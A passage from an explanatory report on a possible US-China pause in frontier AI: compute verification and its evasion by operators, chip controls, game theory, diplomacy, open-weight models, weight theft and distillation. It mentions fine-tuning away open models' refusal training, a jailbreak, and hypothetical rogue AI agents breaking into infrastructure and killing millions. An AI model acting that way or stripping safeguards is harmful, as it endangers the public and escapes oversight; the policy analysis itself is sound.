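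Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round off numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and make an honest operator appear to be cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated inference on Nvidia chips can match to the last bit without running more slowly. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how the model was divided among the chips. The method fails with software that lets chips add numbers in whatever order they become available. Checking enough samples would take only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the data centre.

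So few are enough because of how random sampling works. Suppose that 1 per cent of the declared jobs are false. Each random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on an honest job, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one false job is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks needed is the same whether the operator ran a million jobs or a billion, but rarer cheating takes more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all jobs are about the same size, falsifying the records of 1 per cent of jobs at a site with 100,000 H100s would free the equivalent of 1,000 chips, enough to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in 12 days. Inspectors would have to do their 300 checks within those 12 days to catch the cheating in time.

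But the sample can't include a job that the operator never declared, however many jobs are checked. The devices on the cables help with undeclared jobs inside the building, because the operator would have to explain all the traffic, including any that sent the results of a secret run outside. The doors would still need guards, because someone could carry a model out on a disk. The devices can't help with undeclared buildings, where they wouldn't be installed.

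Accounting is meant to close the gap inside known buildings. The operator adds up the computing time of all verified jobs, compares the total with what the chips could have done, and shows that too little is left over for a forbidden run. Again, how well this works depends on the size of the forbidden run. In a year, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A secret run the size of Astra's would leave about 16 per cent of that unaccounted for, which would be hard to miss. A run of 10^24 FLOP would leave only 0.03 per cent unaccounted for. Even honest accounts are much less exact than that, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips do 50 per cent more work than the operator declares.

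### Tamper-resistant hardware

Governments could build the checks into the hardware instead. Scher and Thiergart describe a small secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory, limit which other chips it exchanges data with, or stop it working when a licence expires. These devices could control a chip even if nobody knew where it was, so finding hidden sites would matter less for chips that had them. Inspectors would still have to find older chips to fit the devices to them.

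Each government would have to trust that the other had not planted a secret weakness in the processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method could rule this out against a highly capable opponent. Their design avoids the problem by splitting the light in the optical cables, so that each side can check the hashes with equipment it built itself.

### Is it enough to check inference?

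Most work on verification is further along for inference than for training. A pause like the one MIRI proposes would still permit some training, and researchers disagree about whether inspectors need to be able to verify that training from the start.

The argument for checking inference first appears in the discussion under Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*. Each inference job is short and stands on its own, so inspectors can repeat it with little compute. Until similar tools exist for training, inspectors could test finished models. The draft adds that imperfect checks may be enough, because a government that wants to cheat in secret has to escape detection every time.

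Critics reply that training is much harder to check. Each step depends on the one before, much of the software doesn't give exactly repeatable results, and an update can make the rest unrepeatable too. If monitoring made training slow and awkward, developers would have a reason to move their serious work to unmonitored chips. One critic also thinks false alarms would help a cheat, because inspectors who see enough innocent mismatches will learn to dismiss them. The same critic expects tests of finished models to give the most ambiguous results.

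Training is harder to repeat than inference, but inspectors can still sample it. If the developer saves copies of the weights during training, inspectors can re-run a short stretch between two of them and check whether the result matches the second copy. False alarms are the stronger objection because they affect every method, including inference checks. Cankaya's draft acknowledges that a mismatch could mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray, and that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation. It proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly close investigations that ends in a finding of either error or bad faith.

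Another weakness of testing finished models is that inspectors can test only the models they are given. Checking inference would not reveal what the outputs are used for, so a developer could run an approved model exactly as declared and use its answers to train another model elsewhere.

For a pause, the two positions differ less than they seem to. MIRI's draft already puts inspectors at the site of each medium-sized training run. If governments confined those runs to a few buildings, people could supervise them while automated checks covered the far larger volume of inference. Another participant in the discussion would start with a cruder check, using the data that cloud companies already collect about their chips. Inspectors could use a verdict of "potentially training" to decide where to go, though it wouldn't prove that training was taking place.

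### What exists at the end of 2026

The published tests are small. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted the chip, is building a pilot system that combines network devices with re-running on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks on racks of H100 servers and publishes both failures and successes. The paper gives no results from either project.

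Very few people work on verification. About 40 attended what Cankaya calls the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties (*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*). A broader workshop in May 2026, on evidence about AI systems that outsiders can trust, drew more than 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

Verification tools that satisfy American engineers may not satisfy Chinese ones. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, then argued for years about how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo holds up as a model, each side measured a blast at the other's test site. This let the two governments compare their instruments on the same explosions, though it could not show that either would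 comply afterwards. The treaty came into force in 1990.

In a joint test, the US and China might each install monitors in the other's data centre, and the host would try to fool them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. It concludes that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both governments can accept will take more research and testing.

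### If the pause began before the tools were ready

A pause that started now would have to rely on access rather than technology. Inspectors would count chips, install cameras and read code. Operators would slow the links between groups of chips, and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many kinds of agreement this way, even at short notice, if they have enough political will and the monitored countries take part.

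If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. MIRI's draft allows for this, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard it as the one reliable fallback, because someone can cut the power to a whole building from a single point and inspectors can easily confirm that it stays off. But the same chips run ChatGPT and other services that people and companies depend on, and a long shutdown would disrupt those services. Chips in buildings that the inspectors had not found could also keep running.

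Each government would therefore have to choose between keeping its code secret and using its chips. The choice would be hardest at military data centres, where a government might find it unacceptable to let foreign inspectors read the code and nearly as bad to switch everything off. A treaty could exempt those sites, but then the other side would have to trust that nobody was training a frontier model there.

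## Would rival developers and countries outside the agreement be bound?

A pause between the United States and China would bind American and Chinese developers once each government had written it into its own law. Developers elsewhere could lawfully continue unless their governments joined, so the United States and China would have to persuade those governments to join or cut off their countries' supply of AI chips. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither has publicly offered to pause or slow AI development.

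### Who would have to obey

No American law now requires a frontier developer to stop training, and a company that holds back alone has little effect on the others. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released the last of four Gemini 4 models on 18 November, the same month Anthropic had planned to start training its next model. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, and he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

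A US law would stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same day, so none of them would fall behind the others by complying. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. Any such law would also have to cover what American companies do abroad, or they could rent chips in a country that had not signed the agreement. The US government already has this problem with Chinese companies, which rent computing power in data centres outside China. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted that access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

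American law cannot stop a developer in China. A treaty would require the Chinese state to halt frontier AI development at private companies such as DeepSeek and in any project of its own. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, expects Beijing to sign and then cheat. It argues that the rule of law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese ones did not. It compares the cheating it expects with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear treaties.

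That is a good reason not to rely on Chinese courts, and MIRI's draft treaty does not rely on them. It would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones. NIPP's objection is stronger against the draft's ban on research into better methods, because that research leaves less for inspectors to see. MIRI would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, and a Chinese engineer would probably risk more by talking to foreigners than an American would. Beijing would also worry that the US government had a secret project, and American courts could not assure it otherwise.

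The remaining developers are in countries that have not signed, and a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If France stayed out, for instance, the Paris company Mistral could keep training models of any size, and the coalition could only offer incentives or apply pressure.

### When would a government choose to stop?

Whether the United States and China would sign a pause, and then keep to it, depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Game theorists describe two versions of the problem. The numbers below are invented for illustration and show each outcome's value to the United States. China's values are the same with the roles reversed.

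| What the governments do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| The US races, China pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The US pauses, China races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Racing earns it 4 rather than 3 if China pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1, although each would get 3 from a joint pause. In the trust dilemma, each country does best by racing if the other races and pausing if the other pauses.

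Proof that China had stopped would therefore not persuade the United States to stop in the first case. Racing against a paused rival is the outcome it likes most. Verification could help there only if it triggered a penalty large enough to change the numbers. In the trust dilemma, doubt about the other side is the only obstacle, and verification reduces it. Suppose the United States thinks that China will pause with probability p. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p). Pausing is better when

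4p > 3p + (1 − p), that is, when p > 1/2.

If a joint race were more dangerous, and so worth only 0.5, the United States would pause at any probability above one third. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this argument for superintelligence, claiming that a race would be so much worse for both sides than a joint pause that they could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect.

A state that pauses usually keeps its chips, so it might restart suddenly and try to gain a decisive advantage before the other side could respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that an agreement would be unstable if governments thought this plausible. But if inspectors could detect a restart almost at once, the cheating state would have to gain that advantage very quickly, perhaps within hours.

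Researchers disagree about which model fits the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, because falling behind a rival is an immediate danger and losing control of AI a more distant one. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries, so pausing alone can only make a country less secure. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the costs of winning can exceed the benefits, and a state that expects this has reason to pause. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China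 Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

The results of these models mostly reflect their assumptions. The prospects for a treaty depend on what the two leaders believe, and their public statements currently fit the prisoner's dilemma better. After the November meeting, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that both governments see AI leadership as vital to their survival and put reducing the risks second. A leader who became convinced that superintelligence would escape its builder's control would rank the outcomes differently.

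### How much time would a partial pause buy?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The first estimate still looks about right, though a little low. In September 2026 McGuire put American laboratories six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. In November, according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Trump claimed a lead of at least a year and perhaps 18 months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but he gave no evidence and was explaining why he would not share American technology.

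All these figures measure how long Chinese developers need to match today's best American models, and building something more dangerous would take longer. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up, and thinks the United States could manage the danger if that were the only objection to a pause. One reason to agree with him is that a developer that learns by distilling a rival's models has nothing left to copy after catching up. A shortage of chips might also slow China, but probably not enough to prevent a single large training run. By Epoch AI's count, China has more than ten times as many AI chips as Fithian thinks OpenAI used to train Astra, although they are spread among many owners.

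The second estimate is harder to check. Frudd reports that Trump suggested in November that no third country was close. But the task takes less computing every year. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, after two years a developer could match Astra with a ninth of the computing, or about 11,000 H100s running for five months. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 chips, those would cost roughly $350 million, which many governments and some companies could afford. A ban on research in the member states should slow the fall in computing needed. Even so, a pause that lasted longer than a couple of years would depend on keeping that many chips away from outsiders.

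### What could the coalition do about outsiders?

Scher and colleagues would first offer countries incentives to join, which could include security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would therefore not have to give up the models that their hospitals and businesses already rely on. MIRI expects nearly every other state to follow if the United States and China lead, given their influence and their position in AI. There is little evidence to test this forecast against, because the two have never led a coalition of this kind.

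The coalition could apply the most pressure through the supply of chips, which depends on TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus the light in ASML's most advanced machines, and no other supplier could quickly replace it. If these companies refused to serve a country, it could not build a modern AI chip for many years.

Micron, an American memory maker, is the only one of these companies based in the United States or China. An agreement between the two powers would therefore need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany to enforce it, and they could ask for a lot in return. MIRI's draft leaves room to add countries with this kind of leverage to the governing council.

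Export controls also don't affect chips that a country already has. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans for governments that still refuse to join. Visa bans might hurt more than usual here, since few people can help build frontier models and a country that lost contact with foreign laboratories would struggle to train more such people. But sanctions work slowly, and a government that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant power might put up with them for a year or two. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt the project, perhaps through sabotage or an attack on a data centre, which could start a war.

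US export controls on advanced chips to China give some idea of how well chip controls work. Nvidia may sell China nothing more advanced than the H200, and only under licence. The US government is investigating whether an executive tied to Megaspeed International smuggled chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. An open investigation doesn't show how many chips got through, but the administration was concerned enough about smuggling to tighten its rules in November. Outsiders would find it harder to smuggle chips past a coalition that included both the US and China, because the two largest AI powers would both be looking for smuggled chips.

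Beijing is also trying to do without American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it wants to build its own supply chain, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times). Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. Bessent has an interest in describing the controls as a success, but even by his account, Chinese buyers are turning down better chips now to be independent later. If they succeed, a coalition without China would lose most of its control over the chip supply. A coalition that included China could keep that control, but inspectors would have to track chips from Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Scher and colleagues warn that such bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer an agreement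 is delayed.

Washington is currently using its strongest tools against China, the country it would need as a partner. Amodei wants this to continue while the two governments talk. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China and better protection against the theft and distillation of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule of 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

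### Where US-China diplomacy stands

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House summary, which mentions no limits on AI development. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and are not arms control. It compares them to the voluntary measures that helped the United States and the Soviet Union avoid misunderstandings.

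An incident channel could still be valuable. If runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would want to know at once whether the attack was deliberate. But the two sides had not said what counts as an incident or who would answer a call, according to experts quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump also ruled out a slowdown at the end of the September summit, telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Prescott (2026) argues in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the meeting may come to look like a fatal blunder, because the two governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

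In early November Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent announced their understanding that AI should not take major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024 the two countries had made a similar commitment to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

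Trump also told the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That week he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both want moderate safety regulations and would work on them together, provided the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. The two statements are compatible if he means matching national rules without a global authority. A body like the council in MIRI's draft would be much harder to reconcile with them. The leaders expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

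Beijing is more open than Washington to international rules on AI, but that does not mean it wants a pause. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. In 2025 he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which would set governance rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. He also promotes open-source AI and help for poorer countries so that they can use AI.

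Chinese state media reacted with hostility when an American company proposed slowing down. After Amodei's September essay, Global Times accused him of trying to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance, in a passage quoted in Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A Global Times article is not a formal government position, but the Communist Party owns the paper. Trump expressed a similar suspicion of China in September, when he said it wants to stop American progress because America is ahead.

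Some American analysts would rather avoid binding commitments even if China offered them. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms because neither requires the United States to hold back while a competitor continues. It points out that the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful for communicating in a crisis rather than for producing treaties.

### Is an international pause feasible?

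Amodei thinks the United States should use its lead to slow AI development without stopping it. In his September essay, he argued that developers could greatly reduce the danger by spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities. Export controls and better security would keep China behind in the meantime. By his estimate of the gap, Chinese developers would catch up if the United States stopped for more than a year. He thinks an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI would itself be a disaster. He favours seeking agreement with such states as far as possible, but warns that their compliance would be difficult to verify.

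This plan requires an extra year or two, but Amodei says the United States has a lead of 6 to 12 months, so the plan works only if the controls lengthen the lead or China slows down too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The fear of authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

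The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States stop first and negotiate afterwards. In Lifland's version, American companies would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show the Chinese government that the United States was serious. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This is a sensible opening in a trust dilemma, because a real sacrifice is better evidence of a government's intentions than any promise. But the halt would also shrink the American lead, and the Chinese government could drag out the talks while its companies caught up.

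The history of biological weapons supports both the plan and the objection to it. President Nixon unilaterally ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed to a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could accept that risk because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials today regard AI itself as the decisive technology, so they are much less likely to give it up first.

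McGuire finds no arms-control agreement that could serve as a model for stopping now. Nearly every treaty between Washington and Moscow that limited strategic weapons was made when the two were roughly equal, and kept them that way. The main exception was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. McGuire argues that Moscow accepted those terms because Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. China still believes it can overtake the United States in AI. McGuire therefore wants Washington to convince Beijing that it can't, and expects a deal to become possible after that.

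Under a pause at today's level, the United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, and China would have to stop while American companies still had the better models. Shared access to those models might make the pause more acceptable to China. The drawback of McGuire's approach is that the United States would have to keep racing until China gave up, and nobody knows whether that would happen before someone built a system that humans could not control.

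MIRI argues that this race differs from the one over missiles. A Soviet missile threatened Americans but not its owners, whereas Scher and colleagues expect a superintelligence built with current methods to endanger everyone, including the country that built it. On that view, neither government would benefit from winning the race, and both would have reason to stop anyone else. The two could then use their combined influence over trade and chips to bring in the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, but they want a detailed draft ready for when it does.

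The physicists Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and have interviewed arms-control negotiators, expect the United States and China to negotiate a pause after a disaster. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. He expects a rogue AI to eventually kill people on a large scale, for example through a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. In his scenario, Trump would then negotiate directly with Xi and would need to be sure that China had stopped, but Harris says the technology to verify this with confidence does not exist yet. The brothers therefore want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools before the disaster.

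Their argument fits the payoff table well, because a disaster on that scale could change how both leaders rank the outcomes within days. But a government whose power grid had just failed might suspect an attack, and the first serious accident might be too large to recover from. A deal between two leaders could avoid a Senate vote, but a later president could abandon it just as easily, and the pause MIRI proposes might have to last through several presidencies.

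## Would a pause cover open-weight models and copies of existing systems?

Open-weight models that people have already downloaded would stay in use during a pause, because nobody can recall them. MIRI's draft treaty would limit how much further training they receive, but it has no rule against publishing or stealing a closed model's weights, or against distilling the model. So models that anyone can run might become as capable as Astra during the pause, even though nobody could lawfully build a successor to it.

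### Why nobody can recall published weights

A government can get a closed model taken offline within days. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and had taken it down by Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreigners' access, apparently over a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic could comply because it controlled the servers that held the weights.

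A letter could not do the same to OpenAI's larger *gpt-oss* model. Its 117 billion weights, at roughly four bits each, make a file of about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A single H100 chip, with 80 gigabytes of memory, can run it. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion weights at eight bits each, needs at least nine H100s. Both models fit within the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, so inspectors would have no routine way to see who was running them.

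Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor requests or close accounts, so the only protection left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy can undo that training by changing the weights, and researchers have repeatedly shown that this takes a tiny fraction of the effort needed to train the model.

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive such changes. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined some of these methods and found that small changes to the test could make a safeguard look much more durable than it was. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. Their models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300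 million tokens (word fragments) of further training on the missing knowledge. That was more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

Filtering training data would be of limited help during a pause. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Developers also have to filter the text before they train a model, so they can't use this method on R1 or *gpt-oss*, which are already trained. It would be most useful for the new, smaller models that a pause still allowed.

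### What the two designs for a pause would allow

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already published | Use stays legal; further training limited to 10^23 FLOP | Old chips can run them until governments phase those chips out; new chips might run only approved models |
| Closed model published after the pause begins | No rule against it | No separate rule on publication; new chips might refuse the model |
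| New open model from a small training run | No approval needed below 10^22 FLOP; approval needed up to 10^24; no rule on publication | Small-scale training continues in practice; new chips might refuse the model |

Scher and colleagues write of models with already published weights that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think governments can still prevent large modifications, so Article IV of their draft bans "any post-training run exceeding the Strict Post-training Threshold" of 10^23 FLOP. R1 and *gpt-oss* would therefore stay legal, although both exceed the draft's limit for new models.

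This is reasonable only if the published models are not very dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a pause based on MIRI's draft, would also permit inference on existing systems because it judges that they can't cause a catastrophe. If someone created models that could cause one, inspectors would have to look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Governments would also have to monitor even small clusters that could run a dangerous model. For a model the size of *gpt-oss*, that would mean tracking single chips, which cost about $31,000 each at MIRI's 2025 price.

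The hardwired pause could eventually restrict even copies that people already have. As proposed in Mint, it would allow chips "capable of fast AI inference on approved models". If the new chips rejected everything else, people could keep unapproved weights but would have fewer and fewer machines to run them on. Gaming computers and laptops would still run the smaller models, and older AI chips would run the larger ones until governments collected those chips.

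Approving an open model also raises a problem that closed models don't, because anyone can alter the weights after approval. Suppose regulators approve *gpt-oss* and someone then removes its safeguards. To reject the altered copy, a chip would have to check that the weights are exactly the ones the regulators tested. It would then also reject a version that a hospital had adapted to its own records. People value open weights largely because they can adapt them, so regulators would have to either approve each altered version or lose control over all of them.

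**Closed models published later.** OpenAI could publish Astra's weights on the second day of MIRI's treaty without breaking any of the rules on training. Article VIII forbids countries from sharing prohibited research, including by "publishing" or "providing controlled tools or chips", but it is aimed at work on better AI methods. A lawyer might argue that the weights are a controlled tool if other people use them for such work. That is a weak basis for banning the release of a finished model, since the drafters could easily have written a ban if they had wanted one.

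A company would have less commercial reason to publish its best model during a pause. Developers are more willing to give away an older model when they have a better one ready to sell, and during a pause they would have no better one coming. A company in second place might still publish its model to take customers from the leader. A government might also encourage publication to win influence abroad, and Xi Jinping already promotes open-source AI. A single release would make the model widely available, since anyone could then copy the file.

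**New open models.** Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP and publish it, because Article IV allows such runs "without oversight or approval from the CTB", the treaty's technical body. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors might approve a run only if the developer agreed to keep the weights closed, but the draft does not require this. The CTB could also test the finished model. Under Article XIII, the results would be used to decide whether to revise the treaty's limits, but a model would not have to pass a test before being published.

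The hardwired pause restricts small training runs less tightly, so it would have to rely on the chips to limit where an unapproved model could run. Holliday described this restriction to Nautilus as an optional feature that manufacturers could add.

### How far open models could rise

A ban on training holds the capability of the world's best model constant, but the best model that anyone can download could keep getting more capable until it reached the same level.

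The gap between open-weight and closed models is already small. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* also describes open models catching up within a few months. An earlier Epoch estimate of the lag, based on the size of training runs, was about 15 months. Open developers therefore seem to match closed models' abilities much sooner than they match the computing power used to train them. Better methods and distillation could both help explain this.

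The leading open models in September came from Chinese companies. Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, led the index with 58. A gap of 12 points can't be converted into months, but it suggests that a lag of four months can still mean a noticeable difference in ability.

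If AI development continued as usual and open models stayed four to seven months behind the frontier, they would match Astra between January and April 2027. Under MIRI's draft, open developers could not reach that level through a large training run of their own. Unless small training runs became far more efficient, a model as good as Astra would probably become widely available only if someone published, stole or distilled one.

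### Stealing the weights

A pause would make frontier weights more attractive to steal. Today a government that wants a model like Astra can try to train its own. During a pause, training one would require a large secret data centre and months of undetected work, while stealing one would only require copying a file. The stolen model would also stay at the frontier, since no developer could release a better one.

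MIRI's draft includes some protection against theft by inspectors, who "may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility", but it doesn't require developers to secure their models. Elsewhere in their report, Scher and colleagues recommend better security to keep models from terrorists and rogue states, but as a step for governments to take now rather than as a treaty obligation. The draft also creates a new target for thieves, because the technical body can ask for copies of models trained in approved runs and could end up holding weights from many developers. The draft requires the body to keep these models secure. They would be models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP, which excludes Astra.

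The slow outside connections that inspectors might impose to verify a pause would help protect weights too. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At 25 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them out in

8 × 10^12 ÷ (25 × 10^9) = 320 seconds,

or a little over five minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about nine days of using the whole connection, which the operator would probably notice. This would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and it would do nothing for copies stored elsewhere, such as those the developer's researchers use.

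### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Both designs for a pause would keep the strong models available to answer questions, so people could still use those answers for distillation.

Small distillation runs would also escape the approval rules in MIRI's draft. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with R1 to train several smaller open models, the largest with 70 billion weights. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. If each example had 5,000 tokens (an assumption for illustration), one pass through all of them would take

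6 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is about a sixth of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires approval, so a developer could make several passes before having to report anything. The smaller models did not match R1, and a small student of Astra would probably fall short of Astra too. But many developers could do this at once and publish the results.

MIRI's draft gives inspectors more control over larger attempts. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer has to show them all its training data, so they could check whether it came from another model and refuse permission if it did. But the draft doesn't require them to refuse, and answers copied from Astra may be hard to recognise if the developer lies about their source.

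The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause in which American companies would have to spend all their computing on serving outside customers. The group worries that a company could get around this by having another firm generate training data with its model and send it back. It therefore suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' conversations. Auditors with access to the companies' systems would check compliance, and whistleblowers could report violations. A treaty could extend this into a general ban on training one developer's model on another's outputs.

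Such a ban would work best against large companies with auditors on site, and would be much harder to enforce against a small group that buys access under false names or a laboratory in a country outside the treaty. The company that runs the strong model could limit each customer's use and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. But if a pause led companies to shift computing from training to serving customers, they could sell more answers and would have a strong reason to do so.

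Theft and distillation are also reasons to slow down early. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to distil and worse models and methods to steal. So even a pause in the United States alone would slow China somewhat. The same reasoning applies to a worldwide pause, because copies can eventually become as capable as the best models that existed when the pause began.

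### What governments are doing about releases

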